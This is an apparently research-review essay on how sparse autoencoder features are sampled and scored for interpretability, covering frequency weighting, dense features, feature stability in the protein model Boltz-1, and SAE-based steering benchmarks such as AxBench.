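Let *s_i* be the interpretability score of feature *i*, *f_i* its activation frequency and *M* the number of features. The two averages are

$$\text{equal-weight average} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i$$

$$\text{frequency-weighted average} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

The equal-weight average is the expected score of a feature drawn at random from the dictionary. The frequency-weighted average is the expected score of the feature behind an activation drawn at random from a body of text, so a feature that fires 500 times as often counts 500 times as much. The sum of the frequencies is the average number of features active on a token.

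Suppose that a dictionary has 990 features that are active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and 10 features that are active on 50% of tokens and score 0.1. The equal-weight average is

$$\frac{990 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.1}{1000} \approx 0.89$$

and the frequency-weighted average is

$$\frac{990 \times 0.001 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.5 \times 0.1}{990 \times 0.001 + 10 \times 0.5} \approx 0.23$$

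So 99% of the features are easy to describe, but an average token activates about one of them and five of the others.

The gap between the averages depends on how frequency and score vary together:

$$\text{frequency-weighted average} = \text{equal-weight average} + \frac{\text{cov}(f, s)}{\text{mean}(f)}$$

If frequent features score as well as rare ones, the covariance between frequency and score is zero, and weighting by frequency gives the same average as counting every feature equally. If frequent features score worse, the frequency-weighted average is lower than the equal-weighted one.

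A random sample of features gives a poor estimate of the frequency-weighted average, because a few features carry most of the weight. In the example, a random 100 features have a 35% chance of including none of the ten frequent ones, and the estimate would then be 0.9 instead of 0.23. Drawing tokens at random and then drawing from the features active on them is better. Paulo and colleagues did something similar for an illustration, choosing four tokens from one sentence and displaying eight features that were active on them. One had a description that covered almost any noun and scored 0.56 on fuzzing, little better than guessing. Eight features from one sentence are far too few to estimate an average, but they show what someone inspecting the features active on that sentence would find.

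### The DeepMind comparison

Smith and colleagues illustrated the problem with an extreme SAE that would score well on the equal-weight average. If the activation vector has *N* coordinates, *N* of the SAE's *M* features together reconstruct it, and each of the other *M* − *N* features responds to one specific pair of consecutive tokens. Gemma 2 9B's activation vectors have 3,584 coordinates, so in a dictionary of 131,072 features, over 97% would respond to token pairs and be very easy to describe. The other 3,584 would do all the reconstruction and could be meaningless.

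Researchers would easily notice the fault in this SAE, because thousands of its features would be active on every token and papers routinely report the number of active features per token. But the dictionary of 1,000 features above has the same fault with only six active features per token.

The usual training methods do little to prevent this. The team's JumpReLU SAEs, which set an activation to zero if it is below a threshold learned for each feature, pay a penalty for every active feature. Averaged over tokens, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the frequencies. One feature that fires on 50% of tokens therefore costs as much as 500 features that each fire on 0.1%. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

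$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_i \left( f_i + \frac{f_i^2}{f_0} \right)$$

The constant *f₀* sets the frequency at which the new term equals the old one. If *f₀* is 0.1, the single frequent feature adds 3.0 to the penalty (in units of λ) and the 500 rare ones together add about 0.5.

The team trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They compared JumpReLU SAEs with the new term, JumpReLU SAEs without it, TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, while Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. A language model described each feature and then estimated how strongly new texts would activate it. The score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the true activations.

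With equal weights, the scores showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs did slightly better than JumpReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. With frequency weights, nearly all the SAEs became less interpretable as the number of active features per token rose. The new penalty tended to improve on standard JumpReLU training, but Gated SAEs had the best scores when few features were active. SAEs trained with the new penalty became more interpretable again when many features were active, and the team could not explain why.

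When Smith and colleagues grouped features by frequency, they found that more frequent features were less interpretable at every level of sparsity. This pattern barely affects an average that counts every feature equally. If 1% of a dictionary's features are very frequent, raising all their scores from 0 to 1 would raise the average by only 0.01. The pattern also complicates comparisons between groups of features that fire at different rates, and matching the groups on frequency does not always help. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, matching left both groups with mostly uninterpretable features and hid a difference between them.

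The team was unsure whether the new penalty was an improvement, partly because it might just split each frequent feature into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. Splitting alone would not raise the frequency-weighted average. If each of the ten frequent features in the example became 50 features that each fire on 1% of tokens and still score 0.1, the frequency-weighted average would stay at 0.23, while the equal-weight average would fall from 0.89 to 0.63. The frequency-weighted average would rise only if the new features were easier to describe than the original. Even then, one reader of the update objected, the new features might be further from what the model represents. A team member replied that this was plausible.

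Frequency weights also depend on the text. A feature for polite requests would count for more in chat transcripts than in encyclopedia articles. Smith and colleagues found their scores for SAEs finetuned on chat data hard to interpret because the scores depended so much on the dataset.

The recommendation was a change for the team, which had previously sampled features uniformly and left out the rarest. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), human raters judged 342 randomly sampled features without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, features from Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher than features from ordinary SAEs (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), and the paper concluded that the two were at least comparable. If 1% of the features were very frequent, the raters would have seen only three or four of them. The study could therefore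 compare typical features from the two kinds of SAE, but not the features active on a typical token.

### Rare features and minimum counts

Researchers usually leave out features with too few activating texts, because a language model needs some texts to write a description and others to test it. The rules vary widely:

- *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) removes features with fewer than four activating texts.
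- *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) draws most of its sample in equal numbers from four frequency groups of a two-million-feature dictionary, but only from features that fired at least 20 times in 16 million tokens.
- *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the SAEBench procedure and discards a feature if nothing remains after its strongest activations are set aside.
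- *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* requires a feature's strongest activation to exceed 0.1 in Pythia or 100 in Apertus.

The final sample size may not show how many features a filtering rule removed. *Beyond a Bag of Features* collects spare candidates so that it still has 100 features per group after filtering. Readers need the number of rejected candidates to know how much of the dictionary those 100 represent.

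The same rule can also remove different shares of two dictionaries. In Paulo and colleagues' 10 million tokens of web text, about 30% of the features in the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with 131,000 features fired no more than 200 times. In a dictionary with 16,000 features, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times. A minimum of 200 firings would therefore exclude about three times the share of features from the larger dictionaries, and a comparison of average scores would partly reflect those exclusions. On the dataset closer to the SAEs' training data, the share of rarely firing features in the larger dictionaries fell to 15%. Lengthening the passages from 256 to 1,024 tokens also reduced the share of features that never fired from 15% to 5%.

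Excluding rare features makes the equal-weight average much less certain. If 30% of the features are too rare to score and the rest average 0.80, the average for the whole dictionary could be anywhere between 0.56 and 0.86, depending on the missing features' scores.

Leaving out the rare features hardly changes the frequency-weighted average. In the larger dictionaries, about 15% of the features, or 20,000, fired at least once but no more than about 200 times. Together they account for at most 0.4 active features per token. One of these dictionaries has 51 active features on an average token, so its frequency-weighted average would change by less than 0.01 without them.

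This stability is a drawback for anyone interested in rare concepts. If a feature for a particular chemical weapon fires once in a million tokens, the frequency-weighted average will be almost the same whether the feature is perfectly clear or meaningless, even if someone trained the SAE to find it.

### Are dense features noise?

Researchers often call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Dense features dominate the frequency-weighted average, so how to interpret that average depends on whether they are faults in the SAE or real parts of the model that are hard to describe.

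Many researchers suspected that very frequent features were faults. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* cites such features in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs as a reason for choosing an older design. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the most frequent features in several SAEs for GPT-2 small and found that some recurred in every SAE. One was more active later in a passage, and another was more active earlier. The ten most frequent features often included pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the less frequent feature in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. The paper conjectured that training had failed in these cases, leaving one feature to cancel unwanted activations of the other.

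In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argued that many dense features reflect real signals. They took the dense features of an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the part of the model's activations that lay along those features' directions. They then trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned far fewer dense features. As a control, they removed the directions of an equal number of other features, and many dense features still appeared. Both results held for two dictionary sizes, and training for longer did not reduce the number of dense features.

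This is good evidence that the features come from something in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it, since an SAE also learns to reconstruct activity that has no effect on the output.

Sun and colleagues also found a simpler explanation for the opposite pairs. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. For example, if the quantity along a direction *d* is 3, a feature with direction *d* takes the value 3, and if it is −2, a feature with direction −*d* takes the value 2. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had a nearly opposite partner. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on the same question, reports that the partners are never active together.

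The workshop paper also reports that SAEs trained from different random starts find the same space of dense directions but divide it into different features. If so, a low score for one dense feature may mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong unit, because the space as a whole could be meaningful even if the individual directions an SAE picks within it are arbitrary.

### What dense features do

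Sun and colleagues looked for several kinds of signal that the dense features in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B might represent. Some features track position, becoming more or less active with distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or passage. A model always needs this positional information. In early layers, many others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".

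Other dense features seem to change meaning from text to text. A pair in layer 12 appeared to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one partner or the other and had a language model judge which partner's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, 2% to 5% of the judgments were "unclear" when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Such features therefore probably exist, but results from the best pairs don't show how common they are. A feature like this would get a low interpretability score even if it had a clear role in every text, because the usual tests apply one description to all texts.

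Some dense features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. In layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 21 that raise or lower the probability of tokens beginning with a particular character. One of them is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. These 21 are about a fifth of the layer's dense features, so the layer has roughly 100. Those 100 are under 1% of the dictionary, but each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so an average token activates at least ten of them.

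Paulo and colleagues found further evidence that standard scores can miss such roles. They raised features' activations, had a language model describe the effect on the model's output, and measured how well the descriptions fit. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test than features with high ones. One feature made the model write words about reputation but scored only 0.6 on detection, because the texts that activated it had no simple description.

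Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they explained fewer than half of the dense features. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their classification covers only one model, with one dictionary size per layer. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that dense features are generally noise, but not to assume that any particular one is meaningful.

Training can also remove dense features before anyone samples them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, penalized features that fire often when they trained dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the penalty prevented high-frequency features from forming. The absence of dense features from these dictionaries therefore reflects how they were trained and does not show that Gemma 3 has no dense signals.

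### Frequency is not importance

Weighting features by how often they fire counts every activation equally, but some activations barely affect the model's output. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, about 40% of the dense features lie partly along directions that have little direct influence on which token the model predicts. Sun and colleagues found that ablating some of these features changed how spread out the model's predictions were far more than ablating random features did, while ablating others had almost no effect.

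An alternative is to weight features by their causal effect. Let *e_i* be the average damage to the model's predictions from ablating feature *i* at a token where it is active. Its average damage over all tokens is then *f_i e_i*, and the weighted score is

$$\text{effect-weighted average} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,e_i\,s_i}{\sum_i f_i\,e_i}$$

The effect-weighted average equals the frequency-weighted average if every feature has the same effect when active. In the example with 1,000 features, if an activation of a rare feature matters 20 times as much as an activation of a frequent one, the effect-weighted average is 0.74. That is much closer to the equal-weight average of 0.89 than to the frequency-weighted average of 0.23. If an activation of a frequent feature instead matters twice as much as an activation of a rare one, the effect-weighted average is 0.17.

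Weighting features by their effect on the model's output addresses the objection that frequency is not importance, but effects are harder to measure. Ablating features one at a time underestimates the importance of duplicates, as it does for units in image networks. The result also depends on which effect the researcher measures. A test that records only the model's most likely next token would miss a feature that changes that token's probability without changing which token is most likely.

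The weights also depend on which prompts are compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) estimates features' effects in Gemma 2 2B by comparing an ordinary prompt with an altered one. Its dictionaries have 425,984 features across 26 layers, but only 10,700 to 31,100 (2.5% to 7.3%) get a nonzero score on any one example. The rest have the same activation on both prompts. A dense feature that tracks position could be essential to the model and still get a weight of zero, because the two prompts have the same length.

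McDougall and colleagues finetuned some of their SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, aiming to learn features that affect the output. This changes which features the dictionary contains, but a researcher who averages the features' scores still has to choose how to weight them.

Smith and colleagues reported scores separately for each frequency group, which avoids depending on a single set of weights. If each group contains enough scored features, readers who know the group sizes and average frequencies can calculate the equal-weight average and closely approximate the frequency-weighted one.

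## Stable and unstable features in a protein model

The frequency of the sampled features can also determine whether a study finds an effect. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook asked whether SAE features that reappear in a new training run are easier to interpret than those that don't. They tried three ways of choosing features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. One showed no difference, one showed a correlation that came partly from a single kind of feature, and one showed a large difference.

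### Features that recur across training runs

SAE training starts from random numbers, which a program generates from a value called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. Feature 12 in one run has no connection to feature 12 in another, so they first had to match the features across runs.

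Pairing each feature with the most similar one in the other run can give two features the same partner. Suppose feature A1 has cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 with features B1 and B2 from another run, and A2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.10. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.00, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Paulo and Belrose applied it separately to the encoder's directions and the decoder's, and called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

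By this rule, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers train the SAE. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in another run when the dictionary had 512 features, compared with 54.5% when it had 32,768 and allowed more of them to be active at once. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that met a strict matching rule rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. A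 feature may therefore fail to recur just because the SAE needs more training.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. Using only the decoder's directions and the same cut-off of 0.7, they found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

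Both teams found that features that recur more often tend to have higher interpretability scores, though there are many exceptions. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and had a detection score of 0.865, but the feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Recurrence can also distinguish trained networks from random ones, which interpretability scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred.

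### The odd-one-out test

Boltz-1 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, called residues. The model's trunk, a stack of 48 layers, builds a representation of every residue, and a second module uses these representations to place the atoms. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Boltz-1's activations for 84,074 proteins, with 2,048 features per dictionary and three seeds.

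They also penalised large weights during training, which affects how many features recur. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), Jedryszek and Crook had tried this on a small language model. The share of strictly matched features among those still in use rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty eliminated most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features in one SAE, so part of the gain may come from having fewer features.

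For the interpretability study, Jedryszek and Crook matched layer 20 features from the first run one-to-one with features from each of the other two runs. They defined a feature's stability as its average similarity to its two matches, and called the feature stable if that average was at least 0.5. For example, a feature with similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 has a stability of 0.55 and counts as stable.

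To measure interpretability, they adapted a test from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). A judge sees five examples, four that activate the feature and one intruder that does not, and must pick the intruder. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The test needs no written description of the feature. In the original study, people were right 65% of the time on 56 language-model features, and their per-feature scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

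In the protein version, each example is a stretch of 33 residues with the activating ones highlighted. The intruder comes from a place where a different feature fires, and its highlights are in the same positions as those in one of the tested feature's own examples. The positions are copied because the real examples are centred on the feature's strongest activation. If the intruder's highlights were in random positions, a rule based only on position would be right 80% of the time. With copied positions, the same rule was right 20% of the time.

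Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and a feature passed if the judge was right in at least half of its trials. An early version of the test limited the judge's answers to 16 tokens, and accuracy was only 17% on 20 features that each detect one amino acid. When Jedryszek and Crook allowed 512 tokens, accuracy rose to 97%. Without those easy features as a check, the low scores would have looked like evidence that nothing in the dictionary was interpretable.

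### Groups matched on frequency

Jedryszek and Crook first compared the most stable features with the least stable ones, choosing groups that fired equally often. They found no difference in interpretability.

Matching is a standard way to remove the influence of a third factor. Schleicher, Eklund and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical matching for conservation science*, give the example of nature reserves. Governments tend to protect remote land, and people are less likely to clear remote forest even when it is unprotected, so comparing reserves with all unprotected land would exaggerate the effect of protection. Comparing them with equally remote unprotected land is fairer. Activation frequency could bias a comparison of stable and unstable features in the same way, since it may be related to both stability and interpretability.

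But a comparison matched on frequency can use only frequencies at which both stable and unstable features occur. In Boltz-1, this restricted the comparison to a high-frequency band where almost no feature was clearly interpretable. When nearly every feature fails the test, stable features can't do much worse than unstable ones, and even a large relative advantage is hard to detect.

Suppose that 2% of stable features and 1% of unstable ones pass in such a band. With 50 features in each group, we would expect 1 stable feature and 0.5 unstable ones to pass, and there is a 22% chance that none pass in either group. The study would almost certainly miss the twofold difference in pass rates. Jedryszek and Crook later found rates of 53% and 6.5% at lower frequencies, which would give about 26 and 3 passes in groups of the same size.

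Epidemiologists call a related problem overmatching. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, describes how matching on a variable closely tied to the exposure under study leaves little to compare, because nearly everyone in a matched set has the same exposure. The problem in Boltz-1 was instead that the outcome hardly varied, even though the groups differed in stability.

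The null result may well be accurate for frequently firing features, but it becomes false when extended to the whole dictionary. A researcher can guard against this error by checking how many features in each group pass before interpreting the difference between the groups. If hardly any pass, the comparison provides little evidence about whether stability matters elsewhere.

### Amino-acid detectors in a broad sample

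A broader sample did show a correlation between stability and interpretability, but features that detect a single amino acid accounted for part of it. Such features are easy to interpret almost by definition, and they tend to recur across separate training runs. A sample with enough of them will show a correlation even if stability is unrelated to interpretability among the other features.

A separate analysis of labelled residues shows how strong this effect can be. Jedryszek and Crook took a set of concepts and found the feature that best detected each one in each of 21 layers. They measured detection by F1, which is 1 if a feature fires on every residue with the label and on no others. They also recorded how often these features recurred, judged by a strict rule like Paulo and Belrose's.

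| Type of concept | Average F1 | Winning features found in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Amino-acid identity | 0.84 | 56% |
| Local shape, such as a helix | 0.67 | 16% |
| Annotated function | 0.21 | 15% |

Across all 735 winners, the correlation between stability and F1 was 0.51, but within each type of concept it was only 0.09 to 0.19. Most of the overall correlation therefore came from differences between the types.

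### A sample from the lower frequencies

Jedryszek and Crook then drew 150 features from the 20th to 60th percentiles of activation frequency, and 141 met the requirements for testing.

| | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 9 | 8 | 53% |
| Unstable | 8 | 116 | 6.5% |
| All | 17 | 124 | 12.1% |

Testing only the stable features would have required 1.9 tests per interpretable feature found, compared with 8.3 for the full sample, a 4.4-fold reduction (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.5). But testing only those features would have missed 8 of the 17 interpretable ones. The count of 17 depends on the pass mark of 0.5, since 61 of the 141 features did significantly better than guessing. The reduction in tests remained when the pass mark was 0.4 or 0.6.

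The full set of tests cost $28.76. Jedryszek and Crook note that, for a sample this small, training two extra SAEs to measure stability would probably cost more than the filter saves.

They had chosen the frequency band after the matched comparison failed, based on another test that suggested stability would help there. That test scored 12,204 features from 21 layers by how well each detected any of 15 labelled concepts, excluding amino-acid identity. The table compares the share of stable features that are interpretable with the share for all features in the band.

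| Activation frequency within the layer | Stable features relative to all |
|---|---|
| 20th to 60th percentile | 1.72 |
| 60th to 70th | 1.47 |
| 70th to 80th | 1.44 |
| 80th to 90th | 0.97 |
| 90th to 100th | 1.02 |

Stability made no difference in the most frequent fifth of features, which fits the null result from the matched groups. Those features would also dominate any frequency-weighted average. The point at which the advantage disappears is less certain, because Jedryszek and Crook found no clear advantage above the 60th percentile when they ranked the features of all 21 layers together instead of within each layer.

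They warn that the 9 out of 17 comes from "a band chosen with knowledge of where stability helps". Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since a gap this large would arise by chance about eight times in a million, and trying three designs does little to change that probability. But the result probably overstates the advantage in other layers or models, partly because of regression to the mean, and it certainly overstates the advantage for the dictionary as a whole. Across all frequencies in the label-based test, stable features were 1.47 times as likely as the average feature to be interpretable.

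### What the judge responded to

The odd-one-out test was meant to detect any pattern that a feature's examples share, including a role in the protein's function. To see what Claude was using to judge the examples, Jedryszek and Crook wrote a simple rule that compares only which amino acids the highlights contain. Over 5,640 trials, the rule was right 36.3% of the time and Claude 34.3%. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude as judge, 16 also passed with the rule.

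In 150 trials, the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that in the real examples, so recognising the amino acid didn't help. Claude was right in 15.3% of these trials, no better than guessing, compared with 34.6% in the other trials of the same features. Claude's instructions to consider amino-acid identity before anything more complex probably contributed to this difference.

Passing the test therefore mostly means that a feature fires consistently on one amino acid, so the finding about stability may largely be that stable features in this band are more often amino-acid detectors. The label-based test offers some evidence for a wider effect because it excluded amino-acid identity, but amino-acid detectors could still pass it. One of its 15 labels was for disulfide bonds, which join pairs of cysteines, so a feature that fires on cysteine could score well on that label.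 The threshold was also low, since a feature needed an F1 only 0.05 higher than with shuffled labels.

If the judge mainly recognises amino acids, a researcher can look for amino-acid features directly. Jedryszek and Crook calculated each feature's residue precision, the share of its strong activations that fall on its most common amino acid. A feature that activates strongly on 100 residues, 70 of them cysteines, has a residue precision of 0.7. Ranking features by residue precision placed the interpretable ones nearer the top than ranking by stability did, with an average precision of 0.77 against 0.40 (1 would mean that every interpretable feature came first). A residue precision cut-off of 0.5 selected 25 features, including 14 of the 17 that passed, and required only one SAE.

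They thought of this filter after noticing that residue precision correlated with the judge's accuracy in the same 141 features, so it needs testing on new features. Its success is also partly circular, because it selects features for a property that helps the judge succeed. A judge that could recognise functional context might rank the two filters differently. Jedryszek and Crook suggest using intruders with the same amino acid as the real examples, so that the judge couldn't use the amino acid to identify the intruder.

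### Features that the stability filter drops

A stability cut-off is a selection rule, and in Boltz-1 it removed many of the features biologists would probably find most interesting. Five of the 17 features that passed were described as linked to functional sites: three to zinc binding, one to lysines at binding sites, and one to a histidine in the active site of kinases, a family of enzymes. The stability filter kept only the lysine feature, while the filter based on residue precision kept four of the five.

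The kinase feature shows that the stability filter can exclude a selective feature. It responds to a sequence of histidine, arginine and aspartate, and fired on nine of the 23 places where that sequence occurred in the test proteins. Among histidines, its activations fell on this sequence 114 times as often as chance would predict. In proteins that contain the sequence, it fired on no other residue. Its stability was below 0.5, so a researcher who tested only stable features would have missed it.

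Jedryszek and Crook divided the 17 features into seven broad ones, whose activation broadly follows one amino acid, and ten context-specific ones, which fire on one amino acid only in particular contexts. The filter kept six of the broad features but only three of the context-specific ones, even though the context-specific features had better-supported descriptions. When Jedryszek and Crook checked the claimed contexts against protein annotations, the claims held for nine of the ten context-specific features and two of the six broad features they could check.

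Different runs seem to find the same broadest detector for each amino acid, but often different narrower ones. In layer 20, 18 amino acids had more than one feature that fired mainly on them. The feature covering the largest share of its amino acid was stable for all 18, while only 29 of the other 78 features were stable.

The narrower features might still recur in another form. Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-2's unstable features, like dense features, together occupy much the same space in every run. Jedryszek and Crook checked for this in the kinase feature and the four zinc features they had found, one of which had narrowly failed the odd-one-out test. For each feature, they measured the space it covers together with the features that fire with it, and compared that space across the three runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.13, compared with 0.36 for amino-acid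 detectors. This shows no sign of a shared space, but five features are too few to rule it out, and grouping features differently might give a different result.

In GPT-2, a stability filter would have favoured a different kind of feature. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%. The unstable features mostly responded to spelling, and the stable ones more often to how words are used. Barez and colleagues write that rare or context-specific features are the ones that vary between runs. Both studies give some support to this claim for rare features, but only the protein study supports it for context-specific ones. The studies also differ in dictionary size, training method and the frequencies sampled, so the type of model may not explain the different results. Before using stability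 to choose which features to study, a researcher would need to test some of the unstable ones in the same model.

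## Features chosen for steering a model's output

To steer a model, a researcher needs a feature that changes what the model writes. But researchers usually find and label features by the text that activates them, and a feature that responds to a concept may have little effect on the output, or an effect unrelated to that concept. Much of the disagreement over whether SAEs are useful for steering is about how to choose the features.

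### The AxBench comparison

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for making a model work a given concept into its answers. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with descriptions written by language models. Each concept was one of these descriptions, and they sampled 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the SAE method used the feature that the description was written for, and the trained competitors learned from examples written for the concept.

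For each concept, the team drew ten instructions from a standard set and generated answers at 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the method on the other five. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (*C*), how relevant it was to the instruction (*I*) and how fluent it was (*F*). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

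$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores 0. The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
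| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting means asking the model to include the concept, using a prompt that another language model wrote. LoRA finetunes a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for detecting the concept and steering towards it. Difference in means subtracts the average activation vector on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Even this simple method beat the SAE at both layers.

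For the last row, Wu and colleagues instead searched the dictionary for the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Averaged over all four layers, this raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 (guessing gives 0.5) but did not improve steering.

Because the test started from a sample of labelled features, 0.191 and 0.140 estimate how well a typical labelled feature steers the model towards its label. Someone who wants a model to write about baseball needs only one good baseball feature, so an estimate for the best feature that a sensible search would find is more useful to them. Wu and colleagues also acknowledged that the labels partly explain the poor results, since Neuronpedia's descriptions often name particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

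### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had used badly chosen features, and proposed two scores to identify useful ones. Both scores start from the tokens that a feature's direction most directly promotes. The team found these tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation vector into a score for every token. They kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens, labelled *L* here.

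The input score compares *L* with the tokens that activate the feature. The team took up to 100 texts on which the feature was strongly active and found the most activating token in each. If *T* is the set of those tokens, then

$$S_{in} = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } T \text{ that are also in } L}{\text{number of tokens in } T}$$

The output score measures what happens when the feature is amplified. The team gave the model the opening "In my experience," and looked at its predictions for the next token with and without strong steering. They took the highest-ranked token from *L*, with rank *r* and probability *p*, and calculated

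$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \qquad S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{unsteered}$$

where |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Gemma 2 has about 256,000, so even a rank of 1,000 lowers *P* by only 0.4%. In practice, the output score is close to the rise in probability of the likeliest token on the list.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

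In the random sample of 100 features per layer, most features scored near zero on at least one of the two measures. High input scores were common in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. A few features scored high on both, but they often promoted a word that goes with the feature's main word. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

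Raising the minimum output score to 0.9 increased the average number of *L* tokens in a 20-token continuation from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random subsets of the same size showed no such gain. But this test is partly circular, because the team used the 20 tokens in *L* both to select the features and to measure their success. A feature that changes the tone of a text without favouring particular words could fail both the selection and the test. AxBench is a more independent test, since its judge checks the answer for the concept.

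### The gain from filtering and the gain from the rerun

Arad and colleagues therefore reran the AxBench test for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, first with all features and then with only those above a minimum output score.

| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
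| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They described the result as a two- to threefold improvement, comparing the filtered scores with the original ones. But part of that gain came from the rerun, before any filtering. At layer 20, the rerun added 0.102 and filtering added another 0.253, or 71% of the total gain. At layer 31, the rerun added 0.247 and filtering only 0.083, or 25% of the total. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

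Arad and colleagues suggested that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher scores in the rerun. They matched instructions to each concept, such as mathematics problems for mathematical concepts, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini.

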